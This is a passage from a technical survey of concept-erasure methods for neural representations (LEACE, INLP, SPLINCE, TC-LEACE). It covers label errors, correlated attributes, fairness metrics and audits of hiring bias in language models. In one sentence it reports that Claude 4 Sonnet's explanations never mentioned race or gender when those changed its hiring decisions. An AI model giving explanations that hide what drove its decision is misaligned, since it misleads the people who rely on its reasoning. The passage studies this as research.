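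The conjecture is about the worst case, though, and there is no evident reason why training on biographies or photographs would make a network encrypt gender. The results on real vectors suggest that most of the information ordinary attackers can use is smooth enough for these erasers to find. An attacker with no key and limited computing power may also be unable to use the information that remains.

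The more realistic danger is that erasure leaves information that is hard but not impossible to learn. In Quirke and Belrose's image experiments, the attacker improved suddenly at about the 16th pass through the data. Stopping its training after ten passes would have made the erasure look far more successful than it was.

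## Experiments with labels and correlated attributes

Linear and nonlinear erasers both depend on labelled examples to define the concept, so they remove whatever varies with the labels. This can include patterns that reflect labelling mistakes and, when the concept is correlated with the task, much of the information a downstream classifier needs.

### What the labels measure

LEACE uses the labels only to compute their covariance with the representations. Random mistakes do this little harm. If annotators mislabel a share e of the examples at random, the covariance with the recorded labels Z̃ is

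Cov(X, Z̃) = (1 − 2e) Cov(X, Z).

With 10% of the labels wrong, the covariance shrinks by a fifth but keeps its direction, so with enough data LEACE makes the same edit. Systematic mistakes can change the direction, because they add a second term:

Cov(X, Z̃) = Cov(X, Z) + Cov(X, Z̃ − Z).

Suppose annotators recorded every biography that mentions children as a woman's. The eraser would then act on a mixture of gender and family life, removing some information about family life and leaving some about gender. A linear probe trained on the same labels would not reveal the problem, because the vectors are guarded for the recorded labels.

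Three common sources of labels introduce different errors of this kind. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled GloVe words by their position between "he" and "she" in the embedding, without human judgments of whether the words were gendered. If sports words lie near "he" and clothing words near "she", the difference between sport and clothing becomes part of the concept that INLP removes.

The race labels for tweets come from a model that uses the author's location and words. Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets that the model labeled with more than 80% confidence, which excludes most writing that mixes dialects. A network trained directly on the tweets predicted race with 83.9% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age, whose labels came from users' LinkedIn profiles. An eraser fitted to the race labels mainly removes dialect. Black authors who write in Standard American English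 may be mislabeled or missing from the data, and a test that uses the same labels cannot show whether their race is still detectable from other cues.

Studies that erase part of speech need a tag for every word, usually from an automatic tagger. The tagger's mistakes are rarely random, because they depend on the same context that shapes the representation. If a tagger often mistakes capitalised words in headlines for names, an eraser fitted to its tags will also remove some information about whether a word is in a headline. Even perfect tags correlate with other properties. A few words such as "the" and "a" account for most determiners, so erasing that category also removes information about which word it is.

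### Changing the correlation by hand

Even accurate labels for a protected attribute can correlate with the task, for example when most nurses in the data are women. Elazar and Goldberg simulated this by drawing 80% of one sentiment class and 20% of the other from the same racial group. Without erasure, accuracy on sentiment rose from 67.4% to 79.5%, probably because race had become a clue to sentiment. An attacker's accuracy on race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data because it could otherwise have scored well by detecting sentiment and guessing race from that.

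Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to similar tweets. They used equal numbers of happy and sad tweets and equal numbers from each dialect, and varied only the share of happy tweets written in African-American English. After erasing race from a hidden layer, they retrained the final layer to predict sentiment.

| African-American English among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy before INLP | After INLP |
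|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 75% |
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 70% | 81% | 66% |
| 80% | 84% | 67% |

Some of this loss is intended. In the last row, guessing sentiment from dialect alone would be right 80% of the time, and the classifier should lose that shortcut. But a classifier that lost only the shortcut should still reach about 76%, the accuracy it reaches when dialect does not predict sentiment. The remaining nine points of loss are unintended. The eraser could have caused them, or the network may have learned less about sentiment before the erasure because dialect was an easier clue. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

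### Why a probe uses more than the concept

In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) attribute the damage to the probes that INLP and adversarial training rely on. They prove that a probe may use correlated features even when those features do not improve its accuracy.

The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Support vector machines do this, as does logistic regression trained for long enough on separable data. Suppose each person has two coordinates, one for gender and one for profession.

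| Person | Original | After one round of INLP | After Mean Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Woman | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Man | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Man | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 1) |

The first coordinate separates women from men perfectly, with a margin of 1. The nearest examples are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and in both, the profession coordinate also matches gender. Tilting the boundary to the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 therefore moves it further from both examples and increases the margin to 1.41. The best probe weights gender and profession equally, although the average profession score is the same for women and men.

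INLP then removes the direction (1, 1), which mixes the two coordinates. Consider a new woman at (3, 1) and the man at (−3, 1), who have the same profession score. The projection moves her to (1, −1) and him to (−2, 2). A frozen profession classifier that used only the second coordinate would have predicted the same profession for both before the projection, but now predicts different ones. A second round of INLP sends everyone to the origin. Mean Projection removes only the gender coordinate here, so this failure comes from the probe's margin and does not affect erasers based on averages.

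Kumar and colleagues make the related argument that adversarial training can favour an encoder that uses gender if this increases the margin for the main task. Suppose an encoder outputs a single number whose sign gives the profession. The adversary's accuracy depends only on the sign, so it stays the same if gender also affects the number's size. Under further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundary, they prove that an encoder that increases the margin in this way also scores better on the combined adversarial objective.

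### Erasing a concept that a classifier never used

To test concept erasure, Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that had no opportunity to learn the concept. They trained one to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, using only examples without negation words such as "nobody" and "never". They trained others on tweets by people of only one gender or racial group. Erasing the concept should leave these classifiers' decisions unchanged.

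They then ran INLP on datasets they had resampled to set the correlation between the task and concept labels. They measured this correlation with κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree, so 0.5 means no correlation. The classifier and the eraser stay the same while κ changes, which isolates the effect of correlation.

For every κ above 0.5, INLP reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing, and accuracy on the two Twitter tasks fell below 60%. Retraining the task classifier after each round did not prevent the decline. The encoder never needed to represent negation, and a probe for negation did no better than chance when κ was 0.5. The probe's accuracy rose with κ because it was using features of the main task.

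Kumar and colleagues ran a more direct test on a synthetic dataset. The task was to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the concept was sentence length. They lengthened sentences by adding the word "pad" ten times and measured how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. With κ at 0.8, the effect had grown to about 25 percentage points by the seventh round, when task accuracy began to fall. Stopping there to protect accuracy would have left a classifier that depended more on length than the original did.

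For adversarial training, they compared accuracy on the minority examples, where the usual correlation fails, with that of a classifier that does not use the concept. Their spuriousness score is

|1 − accuracy / accuracy of the clean classifier|,

so 60% instead of 80% gives a score of 0.25. Adversarial training lowered the score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero, and brought no significant reduction on the Twitter tasks. When it started from a clean classifier, the score rose.

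The sizes of these effects may differ in other settings. The real datasets had only 10,000 examples each, and each INLP probe was trained for only one pass through the data. Kumar and colleagues expect other probe-based erasers to fail in similar ways, but they tested only INLP and adversarial training.

Better probes would not solve the whole problem. Suppose an encoder represents contradiction but not negation. If the two labels are correlated, sentences with and without negation have different mean representations, and the difference lies along the contradiction direction. By the equal-means theorem, every linear eraser that guards the negation labels must remove that direction, so LEACE would also remove the linear task signal. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only features that change when the concept changes, whereas guardedness requires removing everything that predicts the concept's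 label.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, tries to keep the task signal without giving up guardedness. It makes the smallest edit that satisfies two conditions:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

SPLINCE's first condition guards the concept Z, as in LEACE, and its second leaves the covariance with the task label Y unchanged. For a binary concept and a binary task, both conditions can hold only if the two covariances point in different directions, since a matrix cannot map a direction to zero and also preserve it. With more classes, the spans of the two covariances must have no direction in common. The encoder that represents contradiction but not negation violates this requirement, so SPLINCE has no solution for it.

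Suppose the covariance with gender is (1, 0) and the covariance with profession is (1, 1). The only matrix that removes the first covariance and preserves the second sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). If the profession covariance is instead (1, 0.1), almost parallel to the gender covariance, the matrix sends (x₁, x₂) to (10x₂, x₂). The closer the two directions are, the more SPLINCE magnifies what remains. On photographs in which smiling and wearing glasses usually went together, erasing smiles with SPLINCE darkened the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lightened it for people without them.

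Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on biographies by varying how often the labels "professor" and "male" agreed in the training data, while keeping them uncorrelated in the test data. When the labels agreed 90% of the time, LEACE preserved only 7% of the squared length of the profession covariance and SAL preserved 0.1%, while SPLINCE preserved all of it. SPLINCE also gave higher accuracy than the other two as the correlation grew.

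These classifiers were trained with a penalty on large weights, which matters because without one, a retrained linear classifier makes the same predictions after SPLINCE as after LEACE. Both projections discard the same direction, so an invertible linear map converts one set of edited vectors into the other, and the classifier can adjust its weights to undo the difference. When Holstege and colleagues weakened the penalty, the difference in accuracy vanished. SPLINCE therefore makes the task signal easier to use but does not retain more linear information than LEACE.

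The benefit was also small on the full set of 28 professions, where gender and profession are less closely related. After retraining, accuracy was 81.6% with either method. SPLINCE became less accurate on a pronoun task when applied to several layers of a language model. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when preserving the covariance should help.

### Why global and task-conditional guardedness conflict

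Both LEACE and SPLINCE guard the concept over the whole population. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He et al.) proves that this goal conflicts with guarding the concept among people who share a task label. In its medical example, the task label Y is a collapsed lung and the concept Z is a chest tube.

The proof uses the law of total covariance, which splits a covariance into an average within groups and a part due to differences between groups:

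Cov(X, Z) = E[Cov(X, Z | Y)] + Cov(E[X | Y], E[Z | Y]).

Let q be the share of patients with a collapsed lung. For each diagnosis y, let c_y be the covariance between the vectors and the tube label, μ_y the mean vector, and ρ_y the share of patients with a tube. Then

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

This equation holds for any vectors, including erased ones. Global guardedness makes the left side zero, and task-conditional guardedness makes c₀ and c₁ zero. If both hold, the last term must also be zero. So either tubes are equally common in both diagnoses (ρ₁ = ρ₀), or the diagnoses have the same mean vector (μ₁ = μ₀), in which case no linear detector can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. If the tube and the diagnosis are associated, no eraser can achieve both global and task-conditional guardedness while keeping a linear task signal.

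Suppose a detector gives every image of a collapsed lung a score of 1 and every other image 0, so that it reveals nothing about tubes beyond what the diagnosis does. Since 88% of patients with tubes have a collapsed lung, their average score is 0.88, while the average for other patients is 0.11. Global guardedness requires these averages to be equal. One way to remove the difference is to lower the scores of all patients with tubes by 0.77. Patients with both a collapsed lung and a tube then score 0.23, only slightly above the 0 of patients with neither. The scores also now reveal the tube within each diagnosis, because patients with tubes score lower than those without.

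Under a simple model with normally distributed scores, He and colleagues estimate this cost. If the detector has an AUROC of A among patients with the same tube status, its AUROC for separating treated collapsed lungs from images with neither condition becomes

Φ((1 − β)Φ⁻¹(A)),

where β is the 0.77 difference above. An AUROC of 0.90 would fall to 0.62.

SPLINCE is subject to this conflict. It keeps the task means apart, so the equation implies that some covariance with the tube remains within at least one diagnosis.

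### Chest tubes in hospital radiographs

He and colleagues therefore give up global guardedness. Their eraser, TC-LEACE, removes the directions c₀ and c₁ and preserves the difference between diagnoses. It is equivalent to applying LEACE to a two-part concept, with one part for the tube in each diagnosis. Fitting it requires both labels, but the hospital can then apply the same map to every image without knowing the diagnosis.

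They tested it on 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, in which experts marked collapsed lungs and chest tubes. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest radiographs. The eraser, the attackers and the final tests used different patients. All figures below are AUROCs.

| Measurement | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear detector | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
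| Same detector, treated cases against images with neither condition | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Same detector, untreated cases against images with neither condition | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, attacker with vectors only | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, stronger attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

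LEACE reduced detection most among treated collapsed lungs, as the theory predicts. TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the performance the linear detector lost overall. Detection of untreated cases also improved, so the gain did not come only from restoring the chest tube as a clue. Leakage within a diagnosis was almost the same for both erasers, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.021 to 0.014. Neither eraser stopped the stronger attacker, which could be a neural network.

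The erasers would rank differently in an audit that ignored the diagnosis. TC-LEACE would appear leakier than LEACE because it is designed to preserve the association between tubes and diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can predict tubes with an AUROC of 0.886 without seeing any vectors. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors scored lower, at 0.804, but the attack within each diagnosis shows that the vectors still contain information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides.

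That is reasonable if recipients are meant to learn the diagnosis anyway. It is harder to defend if the hospital wants to make it as difficult as possible to infer tubes by any method, because TC-LEACE makes them easier to predict from the vectors alone.

Some of the leakage after LEACE comes from sampling error, so He and colleagues also fitted the erasers on the vectors they were releasing. After LEACE, a linear attacker then scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, it scored 0.502 and 0.483. The conflict theorem predicts the leakage that remains under LEACE. Retrained linear models gave almost the same results after SPLINCE as after LEACE. Subtracting the average effect of the tube using each patient's true label raised a neural network's AUROC within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944, which is the danger described earlier for Oracle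 LEACE.

The evidence is weakest for patients with a tube but no collapsed lung. The dataset has only 170 such images, and about 100 were available to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Among patients without a collapsed lung, the linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). In each split, the attacker's validation data contained only one to nine images with a tube but no collapsed lung, too few to choose between attackers by their performance within each diagnosis.

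The experiment also tested only one attribute pair, with a single strength of association. It cannot show how the benefit would change if the association were weaker, whether it would hold at another hospital, or whether race or sex would behave like a visible tube. Two other image models gave similar gains on the same radiographs, but leakage within a diagnosis was slightly higher than with LEACE, by 0.025 and 0.023. He and colleagues had also explored these data before fixing their hypotheses.

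### Weaker associations on CelebA

He and colleagues used CelebA photographs to test 85 pairs of attributes on four image models. The strength of association varied between pairs, but most were weakly associated. Attributes such as smiling are only stand-ins for sensitive ones. The researchers focused on the part of the linear task loss that comes from comparing people with different values of the concept, where global guardedness should harm performance.

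In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE reduced this loss by 0.020 to 0.022, about two thirds of the total. In the middle third it made almost no difference. In the weakest third it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Over all 85 pairs, the average improvement was about 0.007, which was not statistically significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. Leakage within a task label remained high, though slightly lower than with LEACE.

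Because the benefit depends on the association, it helps to know the loss from global erasure in advance. He and colleagues applied their formula to the unedited CelebA vectors and predicted this part of LEACE's loss with an average error of about 0.003. On the radiographs, the formula predicted a loss of 0.146, higher than the measured 0.128, because LEACE's guarantee held only approximately for new patients.

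## Experiments on the fairness of downstream decisions

Concept erasure affects people through the decisions that a classifier makes from the edited vectors. Researchers who erase gender or race to improve fairness therefore run a classifier on these vectors and compare its errors across groups.

### Averaging the TPR gap over professions

For gender z and profession y, the true positive rate is the share of people of that gender in that profession whom the classifier identifies correctly:

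TPR(z, y) = P(Ŷ = y | Z = z, Y = y).

The TPR gap is the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men. It does not measure how often the classifier wrongly assigns people to a profession, so it covers only part of equalised odds.

To turn 28 gaps into one number, Ravfogel and colleagues use the root mean square. They square each profession's gap, average the squares and take the square root:

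RMS gap = √((1/|C|) Σ_y gap_y²),

where C is the set of professions. Suppose the gap is −0.16 for surgeons, 0.12 for nurses and 0.04 for teachers. The plain average is zero, although the classifier favours men among surgeons and women among nurses. The average of the squares is 0.0139, so the RMS gap is 0.118.

The RMS gives small and large professions equal weight. It also stays above zero in any finite test, even for a perfectly fair classifier. If a profession has 100 women and their true rate is 0.70, chance typically moves their measured rate by about 0.05.

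The RMS also does not show the direction of the gaps, so researchers report the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women. When this correlation is high, the classifier recognises women best in the professions where they are already common, which reinforces the imbalance.

### INLP and LEACE on the biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP on three representations of the *Bias in Bios* biographies: word counts, summed word vectors from the FastText algorithm, and BERT's output vectors. *LEACE* repeats the experiment with BERT only. Each cell gives the value before and after erasure.

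| Eraser and representation | Profession classifier after erasure | Accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, word counts | Retrained | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| INLP, FastText | Retrained | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| INLP, BERT | Retrained | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |
| LEACE, BERT | Original | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 | 0.867 → 0.392 |
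| LEACE, BERT | Refitted | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 | – |

INLP roughly halved the gap on BERT's vectors but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. It also did better than deleting words. De-Arteaga and colleagues' deletions left a correlation of 0.71 for a classifier based on word vectors, while INLP left one of 0.425 without removing any names or pronouns from the text. With word counts, Ravfogel and colleagues found that INLP changed the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" most. Some words further down the list had no obvious link to gender.

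*LEACE* reports a smaller gap than INLP's, 0.084, with a loss of only two points, but is unclear about which classifier produced these figures. The paper first describes fitting a classifier to the edited vectors, then reports a different result for "re-fitting" it. The gap of 0.084 most likely belongs to the original classifier, which was trained on unedited vectors. If so, the fair comparison with INLP uses the refitted classifier, whose gap fell by only a fifth.

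The two erasers also had different targets. LEACE removed one direction and made gender unreadable over the whole population. Ravfogel and colleagues used the variant of INLP that targets gender within each profession, which is much closer to what the TPR gap measures and is a plausible reason for INLP's smaller gap. INLP also removed far more of the vector, which probably explains why it lost more accuracy. The experiments differ in too many respects to show which algorithm is fairer.

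### Why refitting can bring the gap back

Linear guardedness equalises women's and men's average scores over the whole population, but not within a profession. A frozen classifier cannot exploit this because its weights, which relied partly on gender, stay fixed after erasure. A refitted classifier can use other features in place of gender, and may combine them in a way that raises the "nurse" score of female nurses and lowers that of women in other professions. The overall averages stay equal, and the lower scores reduce accuracy very little because "nurse" was rarely the highest score for those women.

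Guardedness can also create a gap in the opposite direction, because of the conflict that led He and colleagues to task-conditional erasure. Refitting can widen this gap. Suppose there are equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, women make up 80% of the nurses and 20% of the surgeons, and a linear score puts nurses one point above surgeons of the same gender. For women and men to have the same average score overall, women must score 0.6 points lower, on average, than men in the same profession. If refitting separates the professions by two points and leaves the random variation around the averages unchanged, the gap doubles to 1.2 points.

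*LEACE* reports only the size of the refitted gap, not its direction, so the result does not show which of these effects was stronger. Either way, anyone who plans to retrain the last layer should measure the gap after retraining.

### Tweets with a growing imbalance

In the tweet experiment from the previous section, Ravfogel and colleagues also measured the TPR gap between writers of African-American and Standard American English.

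| African-American English among happy tweets | Gap before INLP | Gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Before erasure, the gap grew with the imbalance because dialect became a better predictor of sentiment. At 80% imbalance, INLP removed two thirds of the gap, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Part of the improvement may be due to the classifier getting worse. A classifier that guessed at random would have a gap of zero and an accuracy of 0.50, so the gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

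In the first row, dialect did not predict sentiment, yet the gap was 0.19 and INLP barely changed it. The encoder may represent sentiment less clearly in one dialect than in the other, and removing information about dialect would not fix that.

### Hiding an attribute and treating groups equally

The refitted biography classifier shows that decisions can be unequal across groups even when the classifier cannot recover the protected attribute. Using the attribute can also make decisions equal. Hardt and colleagues proposed adjusting a finished classifier's decisions separately for each group until the error rates match. This method requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, information that erasure removes.

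Suppose that erasure succeeds completely and the vectors are independent of the attribute. Every classifier that uses them then satisfies demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove what this costs. If a share p₀ of one group and p₁ of the other are true positives, known as the groups' base rates, then any classifier that satisfies demographic parity has error rates with

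Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

If 60% of a group are qualified and a classifier accepts 45%, it must have wrongly rejected at least 15% of the group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its acceptance rate and its base rate. Under parity, both groups have the same acceptance rate a, so their error rates add up to at least |p₀ − a| + |p₁ − a|, where p₀ and p₁ are their base rates. This sum is never less than |p₀ − p₁|.

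In the hiring table near the start, accepting 45 from each group gives each an error rate of 15%. The two rates sum to the minimum, 60% − 30% = 30%. The bound also implies that at least one group has an error rate of half this difference or more.

If parity is only approximate and acceptance rates differ by Δ, the lower limit on the sum of the errors falls to |p₀ − p₁| − Δ. Zhao and Gordon also derive a version for representations, in which Δ is the total variation distance between the two groups' vectors, meaning the largest difference in how often they fall in any one region. This distance is zero after perfect erasure, but it can still be close to 1 after linear erasure, in which case the bound does not require any error. LEACE can preserve accuracy partly because it hides much less information about the group than perfect erasure would.

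Zhao and Gordon tested adversarial training on a network that had to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year in 1994 US census records. In those records, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much.

| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference between the groups' errors | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 11.5 points | 18.9 points |
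| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 10.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 10.6 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 11.2 points | 2.8 points |

Removing most of the disparity in predictions lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Removing another 0.4 points of disparity lowered accuracy by a further 3.5 points. At a weight of 5, the bound is 19.7 − 3.2 = 16.5%, far below the actual 29.5%, so most of the errors came from the difficulty of the task and not from reducing disparity.

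The difference between the groups' error rates fell only from 11.5 points without an adversary to 11.2 with the strongest one, though Zhao and Gordon describe it as gradually decreasing. They prove that matching the groups' representations leads to similar error rates only if the labels contain little noise and the best decision rule is nearly the same for both groups, conditions that the census income data evidently do not meet.

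Studies that erase an attribute globally and then report the TPR gap push towards parity but measure a different criterion. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge part of this problem in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), cautioning that the TPR gap may be a bad measure when task and attribute are highly correlated, because strong debiasing then inevitably harms task performance.

### Bias in vectors and bias in applications

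The two LEACE classifiers used the same edited vectors, so a probe would find the same leakage in both cases, yet one classifier's gap was nearly twice the other's. Researchers call measurements of the vectors intrinsic and measurements of an application's behaviour extrinsic, and several studies have examined whether intrinsic measurements predict extrinsic ones.

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues ran the largest such test for word embeddings. They made English and Spanish word2vec and fastText embeddings more or less biased by resampling the training text or by moving stereotyped word pairs closer together or further apart. After each change they measured the WEAT score, trained an application on the frozen embedding, and compared the application's precision and recall across groups. The applications were coreference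 resolution, which works out whom a pronoun refers to, and hate speech detection.

In coreference resolution, WEAT and bias had a moderate positive correlation when the embeddings were word2vec and none when they were fastText. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall relationship, but for recall alone the correlation was positive with one way of changing the bias and negative with the other. In Spanish hate speech detection, WEAT and gender bias had no positive correlation under any conditions.

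The study gives less direct evidence about erasers than its title suggests, because the researchers left out projection methods such as hard debiasing. These methods do not change which words cluster together, and the researchers expected them to alter WEAT without altering the application. They also tested only one intrinsic measure, WEAT, which is known to be very sensitive to the choice of words. After Katô and Miyao matched the word lists to the applications, WEAT did predict bias in coreference, though not in hate-speech detection. An embedding with a WEAT score of zero still produced a difference of about 0.1 in coreference F1, which combines precision and recall.

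The data used for the intrinsic test also matter. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examines an intrinsic measure that had correlated strongly with several kinds of application bias when researchers computed both on the same dataset. The measure had no correlation with them (r² = 0.025) when it was computed on a different dataset.

Newer language models show a similar separation between what they represent and what they do. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) asked eight models to guess the social status of people with various Chilean surnames, then to score applicants who differed only in surname. Seven models guessed significantly higher status for elite surnames than for common ones, by up to 62 percentage points. The effect on decisions was close to zero in most models, and the strength of the association did not predict it (r = 0.201), though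 with only eight models that correlation is very imprecise.

An association that has no effect in one test might still have one in another. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction in three small models that tracks how expert the user seems. A user's stated race or gender shifted the models along this direction but had little effect on how complex their answers were. When the researchers pushed the models along it directly, hiring decisions changed considerably. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), adding an amplified demographic signal turned every approval in a sample of 32 applicants with White-sounding names into a denial. These interventions show that the signal can affect decisions, but results from an amplified signal don't show that it does so at its natural strength.

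Removing a direction also may not change the output as intended. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that projecting out a gender direction in language models that make recommendations consistently lowered an internal bias score but may only have redistributed the outputs' sensitivity to gender.

### Hiring decisions by language models

Claims about fairness in hiring should be judged by the decisions themselves. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles.

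With little other context, the instructions seemed to work, and the gaps between groups were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11, and three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. All the gaps that emerged favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description did not remove the gaps.

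Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding eliminated the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not help detect the problem, since Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. The models also responded to indirect cues about race. Mentioning an alumni group from a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, made an interview more likely than mentioning one from Georgetown or Emory.

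Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal vectors of four open models. To find one direction for race and another for gender, they averaged each group's vectors on a synthetic dataset, took the difference between the averages, and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. During the hiring task, they moved the vector for every word at every layer along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. The edit also worked for the college cues, although the directions came from data that signalled race and gender openly.

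This edit does not guarantee linear guardedness. Dividing by the standard deviations generally produces a direction that is not parallel to the difference between the group means, so removing that direction can leave the means unequal. The only evidence for the edit is the models' behaviour.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU), before → after | Candidates accepted in realistic prompts, before → after |
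|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

General performance barely changed in two of the models, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Its acceptance rate also rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot fully explain this increase. Closing a 12-point gap by raising one group's rate to match the other's would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit must have made this model more lenient in general.

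The design also removes the trade-off between equality and accuracy described by Zhao and Gordon's bound, because each résumé appears under names from both groups and qualifications are therefore identical. *PopResume* (2026) criticises audits of this type because inserting a demographic cue breaks the natural relationship between the attribute and the rest of the résumé, and because they cannot separate the causal routes by which a disparity arises. Swapping names shows whether a name changes the decision, but not how real groups of applicants, with different schools and careers, would fare.

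Later audits support some of these findings about bias, though they did not test the edit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of matched profiles each. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.1 points. Every model from 2024 onwards either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by 3.0 points at most, and the largest gap in favour of women was 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. The direction matches what Karvonen and Marks found, but the gaps are smaller. The prompts lacked the descriptions of company culture and instructions to be selective that had produced the largest gaps.

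Other work also finds that instructions are unreliable. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that neither a statement encouraging diversity nor a request for reasoning consistently reduced bias, and that the request for reasoning made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), telling a model to ignore race and gender partly reduced the bias but made its answers less like those it gave when it did not know them. The same comparison would be a good test of the internal edit, because it would show whether the more lenient Gemma-3 12B had moved towards or away from its blind decisions.

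### The case for erasure and the case against

Erasure's main practical advantage is that it needs attribute labels only for fitting the eraser. An employer or hospital can then apply the eraser to people whose race or gender it does not know, which group-by-group adjustment does not allow. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tests a version of SAL that uses people's written profiles instead of attribute labels. In one comparison, this version reduced the TPR gap from 2.8% to 1.4% on a mathematics forum, but only from 11.6% to 10.4% on a computing forum. Removing random directions barely changed the gaps, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the information removed and not from general damage to the vectors.

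The benefit can also persist after retraining. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, used LEACE to remove sex, race and age from vectors of chest X-rays, then trained new diagnostic classifiers. Age groups then differed less in underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier calls patients with a disease healthy. The eraser was fitted on data that included the test patients, so the improvement might be weaker for new patients. Newer erasers may also lose less accuracy. *MUtE* (2026) reports substantially fairer classifiers on both the biographies and the tweets, and a trade-off on the biographies that strongly favours keeping useful information.

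The strongest objection to erasure is that it acts on the wrong quantity. A builder who wants equal true positive rates can measure and adjust them directly, while erasure changes them only indirectly, by an amount that depends on the downstream classifier. If that classifier has more than two output classes, its predictions can even reveal the erased attribute. Where base rates differ between groups, more thorough erasure also moves decisions towards demographic parity, which may not be the builder's goal.

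Editing representations also requires access to a model's weights. As *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) points out, this leaves employers who use Claude, GPT-4o or Gemini through an online service with few options besides prompts. Only the developers of these models could apply an edit like Karvonen and Marks's.

The case for using erasure to improve fairness is therefore strongest when the protected attribute is unknown at decision time, the later layers stay frozen, and the builder can test the final decisions.

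## Erasure as a test of what a language model uses

Researchers erase concepts to make models fairer, but erasure can also help them find out what a model relies on. If erasing part-of-speech information makes BERT much worse at predicting words, and a comparable edit that targets something else does less harm, BERT was probably using part of speech.

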